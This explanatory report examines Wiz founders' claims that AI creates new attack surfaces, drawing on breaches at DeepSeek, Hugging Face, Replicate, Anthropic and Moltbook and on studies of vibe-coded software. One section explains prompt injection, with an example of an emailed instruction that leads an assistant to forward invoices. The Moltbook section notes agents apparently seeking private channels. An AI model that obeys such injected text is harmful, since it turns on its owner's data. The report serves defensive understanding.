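# Wiz founders Assaf Rappaport and Ami Luttwak on AI as a new target for attackers

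## Who the founders are and what they argue

Wiz is a cloud security company. It shows organizations where an intruder could get into the computing systems they rent from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and similar providers. Assaf Rappaport, its chief executive, and Ami Luttwak, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2020 with Yinon Costica and Roy Reznik. Google completed its $32 billion purchase of the company in March 2026. Since 2025, Rappaport and Luttwak have argued in interviews, posts and talks that AI gives attackers new targets and changes how fast they can attack. Luttwak makes most of the detailed argument. Rappaport's remarks on AI are more general, and many of them come from announcements about the sale.

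### From Adallom to Wiz

Rappaport, Luttwak and Costica met on a bus on their first day of Israeli military service, according to Lev-Ram's *Inside the cybersecurity boom, strong team, and bold gamble* (2025). The army had picked all three for Talpiot, a program that puts about 50 top mathematics and physics students through university each year. They met Reznik in Unit 8200, the military's cyber unit. In 2012 the four started Adallom, which made a tool for monitoring the online applications employees were bringing to work. Microsoft bought it in 2015. Lev-Ram gives the price as $320 million, while Contrary Research's company profile, *Wiz* (2024), gives it as $250 million.

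The four then stayed at Microsoft for about five years, longer than most founders stay. Rappaport ran the company's research and development in Israel. Luttwak was chief technology officer of its Cloud Security Group, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Ami Luttwak*. Lev-Ram reports that Microsoft's cloud security business grew from nothing to $1.5 billion in those years.

Their next idea covered only the security of cloud networks. Stephen Ward, then head of information security at the retailer Home Depot, told them directly that it was a bad idea. He already paid for too many security products and wanted a single tool that would scan everything Home Depot had in the cloud. The founders came back with roughly that, under the name Wiz, and 18 months after launch the company had $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

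Luttwak also heads Wiz Research, the team that finds and publishes security flaws in other organizations' systems. It built its reputation by finding flaws in the big cloud providers' systems before it turned to AI companies. In September 2021, it found four critical flaws in OMI, software in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Contrary Research counts such discoveries among the ways Wiz won early recognition, so publishing flaws has promoted the company almost from the start, as well as helping the organizations affected.

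### What a cloud security company looks for

A misconfiguration is a wrong or missing setting, rather than a flaw in the program. Suppose a shop keeps its customers' orders in a database on a rented server. An engineer opens the database to the internet for an afternoon of testing, sets no password, and forgets about it. The database program is working as intended, but anyone who finds the address can read every order.

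A vulnerability is any flaw in software or its setup that an attacker can use, such as the shop's open database or a programming error that lets a stranger past a password check. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to break in. An attacker can get into the open database just by connecting to it. To use a programming error, someone has to find it and then build the exploit, which can take a lot of skill. AI might shorten the work of finding errors and building exploits.

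Databases and code often contain secrets, meaning passwords, keys or tokens that give a program access to another system. If the shop's database holds the key to its payment service, the intruder can go from reading orders to tampering with payments. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider could try to get in or take data out. The forgotten database added to it, and so does every new server, account or online service.

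Wiz's product connects to a customer's cloud accounts through the cloud provider's interface, so the customer doesn't have to install anything on individual machines. It combines firewall rules, permissions and network settings into a map, which Wiz calls the Security Graph. The map mainly helps customers set priorities. A large company can have more misconfigurations than its staff can fix, and the map lets them ignore one in an empty network and first fix one that opens a path to customer records. Contrary Research reports that by March 2024 the product checked for more than 1,400 kinds of misconfiguration. Since November 2023, customers had also been able to use it to find misconfigurations in AI services such as OpenAI's and to protect the data they used to train models.

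### The argument

The founders' case comes down to three claims.

AI services give attackers a new part of the cloud to target. A company that adopts an AI model often connects it to internal data and gives it secrets so that it can reach other systems, and an outsider can probe each of those connections. In September 2025, Luttwak said on Equity, a podcast from the technology news site TechCrunch, that security is "a mind game" and that each new wave of technology gives attackers new opportunities, as reported in TechCrunch's *Wiz chief technologist Ami Luttwak on how AI is transforming cyberattacks*. By June 2026 he was calling AI models "critical infrastructure", like the cloud itself, in an onstage interview that the Israeli business paper Globes printed as *Wiz cofounder*. He added that the number of products that depend strategically on AI "is still small". The flaws in AI services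 can be very ordinary. In January 2025, for example, Wiz Research found an exposed database at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek.

Luttwak argues that AI-written software multiplies weak points. His concern is vibe coding, which means building software by telling an AI what is wanted and reading little or none of the code it writes. He told TechCrunch that coding agents "do what you say" and will produce whatever is easiest to build unless somebody asks for a secure design. Rappaport came closest to this claim in *It's Official*, Wiz's March 2026 post marking the completion of the sale. He wrote that applications now go "from idea to production in minutes" and cited a leak from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a lesson about vibe-coded software. But he was more optimistic than Luttwak, writing that with the right product, customers "don't have to choose between speed and security".

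AI changes the speed of attack and defense. Luttwak said in 2025 that attackers were already using prompts, or plain-language instructions to AI models, to carry out attacks. In June 2026 he said that attackers now turn a newly found vulnerability into an exploit within hours, and that organizations used to count on having about a month to fix it. When Google completed its acquisition of Wiz, Rappaport wrote that Wiz must now work "at the speed of AI". He was mostly describing how quickly customers build software, and neither in that post nor in his statement in Google's press release of the same day did he explain how AI speeds up an attack.

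The claims that AI companies leave databases open and that vibe-coded applications leak don't imply that AI gives attackers a lasting advantage. Luttwak accepts both claims but doubts that attackers will keep an advantage, since he expects systems to end up more secure.

### The main statements by date

- 18 March 2025: Rappaport, in the announcement of the sale and a blog post. The purchase would bring Wiz "deep AI expertise", he said in the press release from Google (2025). In the post, which Fortune's *Wiz founders' bold bet rejecting Google's original offer* (2025) quotes, he wrote that more organizations should be able to "adopt and use cloud and AI securely".
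- 31 July 2025: Luttwak, in an interview with Konrad (2025), in *Exclusive Interview*, for the newsletter Upstarts Media. Luttwak imagined that within a year or two AI might make Wiz's own user interface largely irrelevant.
- September 2025: Luttwak, on TechCrunch's podcast. He spoke about the growing attack surface, vibe coding and attackers' use of prompts.
- 11 March 2026: Rappaport, in his completion post and in the press release from Google (2026). Joining Google would let Wiz protect customers "at machine speed".
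- 27 May 2026: Rappaport, in an interview with the Israeli outlets CTech and Ynet. He said that AI "creates disruption, but also opportunity", that companies would have to reinvent themselves and that Israel was falling behind, according to the summary in CTech's *Assaf Rappaport*, the outlet's index of stories about him.
- June 2026: Luttwak, on stage at the Globes TECH IL conference. He spoke about models as infrastructure, repair within hours and the reasons for the sale.
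- 27 September 2026: Rappaport, in an interview that CTech reported. His subjects were the Google deal, wealth, tech culture and his own public role.

Rappaport's May interview was about AI as an economic upheaval, and his 2025 statements were about what Google could do for Wiz. Luttwak, not Rappaport, explains how particular attacks work and why AI companies are exposed.

### Why they sold to Google

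Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, first emailed Rappaport in March 2024, but Rappaport missed the email for two months. Within weeks of the two sides meeting, Google had offered $23 billion, roughly double Wiz's valuation. Rappaport turned it down that July. He had been steering Wiz toward a stock market listing, and he told Lev-Ram that the founders "had some natural reservations" and that everything was happening too quickly. Less than a year later, Google offered $32 billion, plus a $3.5 billion fee if the deal fell through. By then the US government had also become friendlier to large mergers. In September 2026 Rappaport told CTech that somebody had also handed him an envelope with $30 billion written on it, and that he had said no at once.

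Rappaport told Lev-Ram that he changed his mind after getting to know Google's people and culture, and that "saying yes the second time felt natural". His public statements in March 2025 focused more on business. He wrote in a post quoted in CRN's *Wiz CEO* that the deal would "accelerate our rate of innovation", and in Google's press release he named additional resources and AI expertise as the benefits.

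Luttwak gave AI a larger role in the decision. At the June 2026 conference, the interviewer reminded him that he had once named Gemini, Google's AI model, as a reason for saying yes to Google. Luttwak agreed that it had been part of the decision. To take Wiz to the next level, he said, "you had to team up with Google" and get access to its AI researchers. He was looking back two years and conceded that "when you think about it today, everything is clear", so hindsight probably affects his account. But Rappaport mentioned AI expertise in the original announcement, so the founders did not invent the reason afterwards. It is unclear how much AI mattered to them compared with another $9 billion.

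Google's reasons for buying Wiz overlapped with the founders' argument. Its corporate customers wanted assurance that their data was safe in its cloud, and Wiz's tools were in demand. The deal closed after American regulators cleared it in November 2025 and European regulators did so in February 2026. By then, Google was saying the joint product would detect threats made with AI models, protect AI models from attack, and use AI to help security staff. The Jerusalem Post's *No. 7* (2026) noted in September that Rappaport still runs Wiz, which keeps its brand inside Google Cloud.

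### What they stand to gain

Wiz sells protection against the dangers its founders describe. It offers a platform for securing AI applications and a set of AI agents that investigate and repair weaknesses. In its marketing, Wiz makes much the same argument as Luttwak. A product announcement from April 2026 described misconfigurations and unrepaired flaws as old problems that AI has amplified. Rappaport says Wiz's customers include most of the leading AI laboratories, and they include more than 65% of the Fortune 100, according to Wiz's *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*. Google sells AI models, the cloud services on which customers run them, and now a larger set of tools for defending both.

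Rappaport also invests his own money in the field. CTech's *Assaf Rappaport's 2026 deal spree* (2026) reports that he made at least ten investments in the first half of 2026, at least six of them in companies that sell security. NewCore works on controlling who and what can log in to a company's systems, a problem that grows as AI agents get access to them. A Security builds AI systems to counter "machine-speed attacks", and Ocean Security defends against AI-written emails that impersonate people. Engram is building a "memory layer" so that AI models can retain what an organization knows. Rappaport has also joined Merav Bahat, whose company Dazz was earlier bought by Wiz, in setting up a fund of $25 million to $30 million for AI infrastructure and AI-driven security. Since Wiz was sold entirely for cash, his wealth presumably depends less on its revenue now, but his new security investments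 should still benefit if companies come to fear AI-driven attacks.

The seller's motive does not make the claims false. It hardly matters for findings such as an open database, because the owner can check the report and close the hole.

It matters more for claims about how common or urgent a problem is. Wiz Research chooses where to look and what to publish, and it has good reason to choose fashionable targets. Its run of striking discoveries at AI companies therefore proves that the flaws exist, but not that AI companies are worse than banks or hospitals. Luttwak based his remark about exploits within hours on "statistics" that he did not identify on stage. His warning that any company failing to respond "really, really quickly" will become irrelevant also encourages companies to buy products like his.

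Some of what Luttwak says weakens Wiz's sales pitch, which makes it a little more credible. He volunteered that few products yet depend on AI, that hype usually runs ahead of reality (though he thinks this is no longer true in security), and that AI might make an interface Wiz had spent heavily on redundant. Rappaport's investments suggest that he believes the forecast too, though he could be wrong.

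The sale created another conflict of interest, which works in the opposite direction. Wiz Research used to publish flaws in Google's cloud, as it did in Amazon's and Microsoft's, but Google now owns Wiz. If the team now reports fewer problems in Gemini or Google Cloud than in rival services, that will be weak evidence that Google's services are safer.

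## AI companies and model services as targets

Most companies that use an AI model send questions, documents and customer records to a provider's servers, where the model runs. The provider therefore holds data from many customers, along with credentials for some of their other systems. Amazon and Microsoft have been in a similar position for well over a decade and have had time to build security teams to match, while many AI companies reached it within a year or two. In January 2025, Wiz argued that AI companies had become "critical infrastructure providers" without the safeguards that normally come with the role. If that is right, a break-in at one AI company can harm many other companies and is easier to carry out than one at an established cloud provider. Wiz reported in 2024 that more than 70% of cloud environments already contained AI services.

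When Luttwak called models "critical infrastructure" in June 2026, he was worried about losing access to them, which can happen without a break-in. Globes had asked him what Israel should conclude from a US government ban on AI models. He answered that people need to "plan for resiliency", for instance by thinking about where a data center stands and what they would do if they lost it. A hospital that relies on one provider's model to sort referrals, for example, would need a second provider or a way to manage without AI. Such dependence makes an attack more serious, since an intruder could also cause an outage, but it doesn't show that AI companies are easy to attack. Much of the evidence for that comes from Wiz Research.

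### The open database at DeepSeek

In late January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's free AI assistant overtook ChatGPT in app downloads. Wiz Research checked how much of DeepSeek's systems an outsider could reach. The team listed the company's public web addresses and found about 30, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. It then looked for less common ways of connecting to the same machines and found two that led to a database that required no password. According to Wiz, the search took minutes.

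Anyone who found the database could run commands on it from a web browser. The researchers listed its contents and found a table with more than a million log lines, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The oldest entries dated from 6 January, though that doesn't show when the database became reachable. An intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have been able to copy passwords and files from the server, which the researchers did not try.

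Wiz wasn't sure whom to warn, so it sent the details to every DeepSeek email address and LinkedIn profile it could find, according to Silicon UK's *Sensitive DeepSeek Data Exposed Online*. Nobody replied, but DeepSeek closed the database within half an hour. Luttwak said in Reuters' *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, cyber firm says* that DeepSeek "took it down in less than an hour." He added that the database was "so simple to find" that he believed others had found it too.

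DeepSeek left a database unlocked, the same mistake a shop makes when it forgets to secure its customer orders. Wiz wrote that "the real dangers often come from basic risks" while most attention goes to futuristic ones. The contents of DeepSeek's database were unusual, however, because people tell a chatbot things they would never type into an order form. DeepSeek fixed the problem quickly, which counts in its favor, but it had millions of new users and no obvious address for security warnings, which suggests that its security had not kept up with its growth.

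### Services that run other people's models

Wiz Research had begun investigating AI companies a year earlier, with services that run customers' models on shared machines. A model is mostly a very large file of numbers, but some common file formats can also contain code that runs as soon as a machine loads the file. A service that accepts models from anyone may therefore be running strangers' programs, and it has to keep each one away from other customers' data.

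Hugging Face is one of the best-known of these services. The researchers took a copy of GPT-2, an ordinary language model, added their own code and uploaded it. Hugging Face scanned uploads for such code and marked files it considered dangerous, but ran them anyway because many legitimate models used the same format. Once their code was running, the researchers used what Wiz called "a fairly common misconfiguration" in the underlying Amazon service to gain wider permissions. They could then read secrets that might have given them access to other customers' models. In a second test, they found they could overwrite other customers' applications in a shared internal store.

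Hugging Face worked with Wiz to fix the flaws and adopted Wiz's scanning product. CTech's *Wiz uncovers security flaws at AI-as-a-Service platform Hugging Face* quotes Shir Tamari, Wiz's head of research, rather than a founder. Tamari said the same problems "could affect any AI-as-a-service provider".

The team soon uploaded another doctored model to Replicate, a similar service, and found that its program shared a network connection with a part of Replicate's system that handled requests from many customers. Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models* describes how the researchers used that connection to intercept a request, read it and change the answer. They tested this on a second account of their own, but an attacker could have read every Replicate customer's prompts and results. Replicate fixed the flaw promptly after Wiz reported it in January 2024, and Wiz said no customer data had been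 compromised.

The third company was SAP, the German maker of business software. Wiz found five flaws in SAP's service for building and running AI that let its researchers reach customers' credentials for their Amazon, Microsoft and SAP cloud accounts. SAP patched all five on 15 May 2024, SecurityWeek reported. The weakness of SAP's new AI service fits poorly with the claim that AI companies grew too fast, since SAP had been selling software for half a century.

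Wiz's *SAPwned* offers another explanation, that AI services are "more susceptible" to failures of separation between customers because running a customer's model amounts to running whatever code the customer likes. But Amazon and Microsoft also run whatever code their customers like when they rent out servers. They have just had longer to learn how to keep customers apart. So the 2024 findings probably reflect the immaturity of these services more than anything inherent in AI.

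### Secrets left in public code

In November 2025, researchers for Wiz's *Exposure Report* searched GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code, for secrets leaked by companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. Of the companies with a GitHub presence, 65% had leaked at least one secret that Wiz could verify. The researchers searched more deeply than an ordinary scan does, going through old versions of files, deleted copies and employees' personal projects, so the 65% should not be compared with figures from shallower searches.

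The count also combines serious and minor leaks. One secret gave access to about 1,000 private models at a company Wiz did not name, while others may have exposed very little.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the affected company or got no reply. This is arguably better evidence of neglect than the 65% leak rate, because any company can leak a key by accident, but one that takes security seriously has someone who reads the warnings. LangChain and ElevenLabs, two of the better-known companies on the list, fixed their leaks promptly.

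A company's size didn't determine whether it leaked secrets. One company with a leak had no public code projects and only 14 members on GitHub, while another with 60 projects and 28 members had no leak that Wiz could find. Wiz concluded that the larger company probably managed its secrets well and that leaks are preventable.

### Black October

The evidence so far came from researchers who stopped before doing damage, but the October 2026 incidents involved thieves. At the end of that month, *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, by Read and McCarthy (2026), who both work at Wiz, listed nine companies that had disclosed security incidents since the start of October. The companies run AI models, or provide tools and hosting for programmers who build with them. By 3 November the list had grown by three, including Brev, owned by the chipmaker Nvidia. WorkOS had also disclosed a breach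 by 4 November, according to *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026).

The companies gave different causes. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI said that intruders had obtained credentials. Warp suspected a supplier, and OpenCode blamed a "legacy system". Railway was less to blame, since the attackers used a previously unknown flaw in the system it uses to build customers' software, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. Several others had not yet explained what went wrong. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also saw signs that AI agents had carried out the attacks. In *Agentic Attacks*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) followed this trend into November.

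The attackers everywhere had much the same aim, which was to find stored keys, especially keys to AI models. Running a leading model is expensive, so a thief with a stolen key can use the model at the owner's expense or sell the access to others, a practice called LLMjacking. Read and McCarthy followed one business's key after a breach at a supplier. Somebody tested it within 30 minutes of the theft. Four days later the thieves began using it heavily. They sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours before the key stopped working, and about 90% of the requests succeeded. Unauthorized AI use with keys stolen from Railway cost roughly $740,000. Zeabur is closing down because of its breach.

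Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that a criminal group also stole billing information and secrets belonging to a "limited number" of Fireworks' more than 10,000 customers. Later in the month, intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through an outside cloud provider and reached datasets. One of the affected customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. The attackers read AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*. The breach could therefore expose private conversations of Notion users who had never heard of Fireworks.

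These breaches are the best support so far for half of the claim, that AI services hold things thieves badly want and that a break-in at one supplier spreads to its customers. They are weaker evidence that AI companies neglect security, because attackers can use a previously unknown flaw to breach even a careful company.

The label "AI developer platform" is also broad. TechRadar calls Railway a cloud hosting firm. Thieves reportedly stole about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys that Railway customers had stored there. Attackers also targeted suppliers other than AI companies that same October. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes how intruders used credentials from Qubole, a cloud data service that is not on the list, to enter its customers' Amazon accounts and collect secrets.

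### The intrusion at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is much larger than the companies on that list and has more to spend on security. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools, announced that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. It ran the test under a program in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through software Anthropic buys from other companies for sales, personnel and administration. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

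Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but called it limited. It said that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, the company's source code or its model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it". The spokesperson added that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The 12 hours presumably exclude those days.

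凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) adds that the researchers could see some business contacts and basic account records of customers and partners. The two companies still disagree about the rest. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and not fully following the program's rules, while Cathedral replies that it kept its access to data to a minimum.

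Alex Stamos, head of information security at the AI coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Washington Post. According to Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), he thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but also called outside applications connected to company systems an enormous problem for everyone. A bank that bought the same sales software might have had the same vulnerability.

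An earlier incident at Anthropic also began with an outside company. In April 2026, a small group got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had restricted to selected users, by guessing its web address in a contractor's systems. Anthropic found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. The group sought something only an AI company has, but got it through a guessable address, which is a very old security weakness.

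### New attack surface or old mistakes

Most of these failures could have happened to any company with a website. People were leaving databases open, publishing keys and trusting careless suppliers long before ChatGPT. Wiz researchers Ben Sasson and Riancho (2025) wrote in *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, their slides for the Black Hat security conference, that AI brings a new set of software "with new attack vectors", but also that "AI security is infrastructure security".

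Prompt injection is the clearest example of a new kind of attack. An attacker puts instructions into text that a model will read, and the model follows them. Suppose an AI assistant can read and send a company's email, and a stranger sends a message that includes a request to forward the latest invoices to an outside address. A human assistant would probably recognize the trick. The model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and it may follow both. Conventional software has a well-tested defense against the equivalent attack, because a programmer can make a database treat whatever a customer types as data and never as a command. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to resist such attacks and limiting what it is allowed to do, but they cannot eliminate it.

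Even so, prompt injection was not used to gain access at DeepSeek, and the October companies had not named it as a cause when Read and McCarthy wrote. Prompt injection may become more important as companies give agents access to more systems.

Malicious model files are a partly new threat. Nobody uploaded language models to shared servers 15 years ago, but programmers have long known that loading untrusted files in the format used in the Hugging Face test is dangerous, and the format's documentation warns against it. The damage at Hugging Face also depended on an ordinary misconfiguration. Unit 42, the research team of Wiz's competitor Palo Alto Networks, found a similar mix of new and old problems in Google's Vertex AI service. An attacker could have replaced a model while a customer was uploading it and then run code on the machines that served it. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* traces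 this to a predictable storage name and a missing check on who owned the storage. Google has fixed the flaw.

Part of the dispute is about words. Each new AI service enlarges the attack surface, as Luttwak says, even if skeptics are right that the mistakes are familiar and there is little new to learn. The evidence so far suggests that companies could have prevented many of these incidents with passwords, scans for leaked keys, proper separation between customers and closer checks on suppliers, though prompt injection requires other defenses.

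### The missing comparison

A list of failures doesn't show the failure rate, because it leaves out companies where researchers found nothing and companies that nobody examined.

The GitHub count comes closest to a rate, but Wiz did not scan a comparable group of companies outside AI. In an earlier study, its researchers assumed that any company with enough code on GitHub has exposed secrets. If that is true, 65% might be normal outside AI too.

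A fair test would pair AI companies with others of similar age, size and amount of public code, scan both groups the same way, and count open databases and working keys. It should also record how long each company takes to respond to a warning. Age is the most important trait to match. If AI companies do worse than established banks but no worse than other young software companies, then youth and fast growth explain the problem, and it should fade as they mature. If they also do worse than other startups, the cause is something about the AI business, perhaps the number of keys it needs or the pressure to release products quickly. To compare actual break-ins, somebody would have to count every comparable supplier in October 2026, including those that attackers left alone.

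Wiz could do some of this itself. Its product already checks its customers' cloud settings, and Rappaport says those customers include most of the leading AI laboratories. Wiz could therefore publish the rate of serious misconfigurations at AI companies alongside the rate at its other customers. Companies that pay for Wiz are probably more careful than average, but that would be true of both groups.

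## Software written by AI and the security checks it outruns

Few companies run AI models for others, but staff at almost any company can now build software with one. Luttwak described the effect on security teams in a 2025 interview with Business Insider, which The American Bazaar quotes at length. Large companies used to send new software through a central security team, which he compared to a building inspector. Anyone who wanted to build something went to the inspector for instructions. That worked while building was slow. Now a developer can vibe code an application in an hour, and Luttwak said there are "hundreds of developers for every one security person". The business pushes developers to move fast, so they tell the security team they will deal with security later.

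### More applications than anyone can review

If a proper security review takes two hours, a hypothetical company with 200 developers who each ship one application a week would need 400 hours of review a week. One reviewer working 40 hours could check 20 applications, and the other 180 would wait or ship unchecked. Nine more reviewers would close the gap, but only until the developers started shipping two applications a week.

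Luttwak's remedy is to have developers do the security work themselves. "If you build it, you have to own it," he said, adding that nothing else scales. He wants security tools that developers can use without a specialist and that are as easy to use as an iPhone. At the invented company, each developer would run a tool that looks for published keys, open databases and similar mistakes, then fix whatever it found. If the tool cleared nine applications in ten, the remaining 20 would exactly fill the reviewer's week, and the company would depend on the tool to pick the right 20.

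The remedy, which Wiz sells, requires a lot from the builder. Making people responsible for an application doesn't teach them to secure it, and vibe coding lets people who have never had to learn this build applications.

### Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post and people watch. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, said he "didn't write one line of code" for it, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026). It became famous within days, partly because the agents seemed to be founding religions and looking for ways to talk in private.

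On 31 January, Wiz researchers browsed Moltbook as ordinary visitors and read the program files that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* recounts that within minutes they found the address of the site's database and a key to it. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a hosted database service that designs this kind of key to be public. Supabase relies on separate access rules, called row-level security, to decide which records a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so the key gave access to the whole database. The researchers requested a few agents' records, which a correctly configured database would have withheld, and received the agents' names and tokens.

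The database held tokens for about 1.5 million agents, and anyone with an agent's token could post and send messages as that agent. It also held 4,060 private conversations, some containing keys to OpenAI accounts. Visitors could also change posts, which may have been more dangerous than the leak because thousands of agents read those posts and an attacker could have put prompt injections in them. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, reports that the security researcher Simon Willison warned about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted text and send messages out.

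Wiz contacted Schlicht that evening, and he closed the last hole a little over three hours later, after four rounds of repairs. After the second round, private messages were safe but anyone could still edit posts. Another researcher, Jamieson O'Reilly, had found the same misconfiguration independently, and 404 Media reported it. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, O'Reilly said that two database commands would have turned on the protection. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent social network Moltbook left millions of credentials publicly exposed* (2026) reports that there is no evidence that anyone exploited the data first.

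News reports gave different figures for the number of email addresses exposed. Reuters reported more than 6,000, belonging to owners of agents, while others reported 35,000. The figures in Wiz's post account for the difference. The 35,000 is the total, and 29,631 of those addresses belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a product for developers. Subtracting them leaves about 5,400, which is close to Reuters' figure, given that Wiz rounded its total.

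Luttwak told Reuters that the flaw was a classic byproduct of vibe coding, in which "many times people forget the basics of security".

Moltbook shows that people can use AI to build a hugely popular site without setting the most basic access rules. Because of O'Reilly, that finding doesn't depend solely on Wiz, which sells security products. But one case can't show how often this happens, or whether a programmer working without AI would have made the same mistake.

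Gal Nagli, who investigated Moltbook for Wiz, told Nolan that the team had found the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications. In a separate investigation of vibe-coding platforms, Wiz found applications that checked passwords entirely in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can tamper with the check. Wiz also reported that one in five organizations exposes itself to risk by building on these platforms, but that figure does not measure what share of their applications have a serious flaw.

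### Who is behind an agent

Moltbook's database listed only about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, or 88 agents each. But Nagli told Fortune (2026) that he had instructed his agent to register a million users. If the 1.5 million includes them, everyone else averaged about 30 agents each. The site set no limit on registrations, and a person could post as an "agent" by sending the site a simple web request.

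Luttwak saw a wider problem in this, telling Nolan, "The new internet is actually not verifiable. There is no clear identity." He told Reuters that nobody could tell which posters were AI agents and which were human, then laughed and added, "I guess that's the future of the internet."

A site can establish who owns each agent by checking a person's identity and tying the agent to that person. When Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March 2026, Meta executive Vishal Shah described a registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*. Proving that an AI wrote a particular post is much harder, because people can write the text themselves and have their agents publish it.

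For most companies, ownership is probably the more important of the two. If an agent requests the payroll file, the company's system has to identify whom the agent is acting for and check what that person may see. It hardly matters whether a human typed the request. But a registry of owners is only as reliable as the protection of its tokens, because the system can't distinguish an agent from a thief using its token.

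### Worse code or less checking

Luttwak blames people who forget about security, but AI may also write less secure code than programmers do. Better models could largely fix insecure code, but they will help less if the main problem is that people have stopped reading the code, because people will trust better models with more. At Moltbook, the AI built a site without access rules and nobody checked.

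In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written code with SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 features from real open-source projects. Human programmers had once written each feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature, described what it should do without mentioning the vulnerability, and had an AI agent write it again. They then tested whether the code worked and, separately, whether it was secure. The agent with the most working solutions, which used Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote working code for 57% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8% of all tasks.

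One of the insecure solutions was a password check for Django, a popular tool for building websites. The agent's version accepted and rejected passwords correctly, so someone who tried logging in wouldn't notice the flaw. But in some cases it skipped the slow part of the check and responded immediately, so an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed.

Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a security company, runs its own version of SusVibes and published scores in March 2026. Its September scores appear in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

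| Model and coding tool | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor | 84.4% | 7.8% | 9% | Endor Labs, March 2026 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% | Endor Labs, March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% | Haynes, September 2026 |
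| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% | Haynes, September 2026 |

The best score for secure code more than doubled in six months. This supersedes Wessling's earlier finding, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), that newer and larger models were no more secure. More than half of the best model's working code was still insecure. The scores are only roughly comparable with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Endor Labs leaves out tasks where a model seems to remember the published fix from its training. The coding tool also affects the score. When Endor Labs repeated the test, Claude Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% for secure code in Claude Code and 29% in Cursor.

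SusVibes can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do. Zhao and colleagues chose the tasks because human programmers had got them wrong, so those programmers would have scored zero on their first attempt. This selection also raises the failure rate. *Securing AI-Generated Code* reports that Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 AI-written files in public projects and found a recognized type of weakness in 12.1% of them. Most such studies have no matching sample of human code, as *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes.

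In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct comparison. They ran an automatic vulnerability scanner over code changes from records of real programmers working with coding agents. Vibe-coded changes, where people left the writing almost entirely to the agent, introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of changes that people wrote alone and 3.2 times the rate of changes that people and agents wrote together. These figures imply that joint changes introduced vulnerabilities at only about 1.2 times the rate of purely human ones, so most of the extra risk appeared in vibe-coded changes.

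This fits Luttwak's view but doesn't prove it. People may vibe code quick experiments and take more care over important software, so the difference may come partly from the kind of project. The study also compares code by who wrote it, not by who read it, and a careful programmer might check every line an agent writes without changing any.

Other research gives some support to the idea that people check less. Ji and colleagues, also cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, documented developers who trusted AI code too much, skipped critical review and rated it as more secure than human code. But *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) notes that two earlier user studies of programmers with AI assistants reached partly conflicting conclusions. The two causes can also reinforce each other. If nobody catches a flaw, an agent that follows existing patterns could copy it into new features, a danger that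 *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines.

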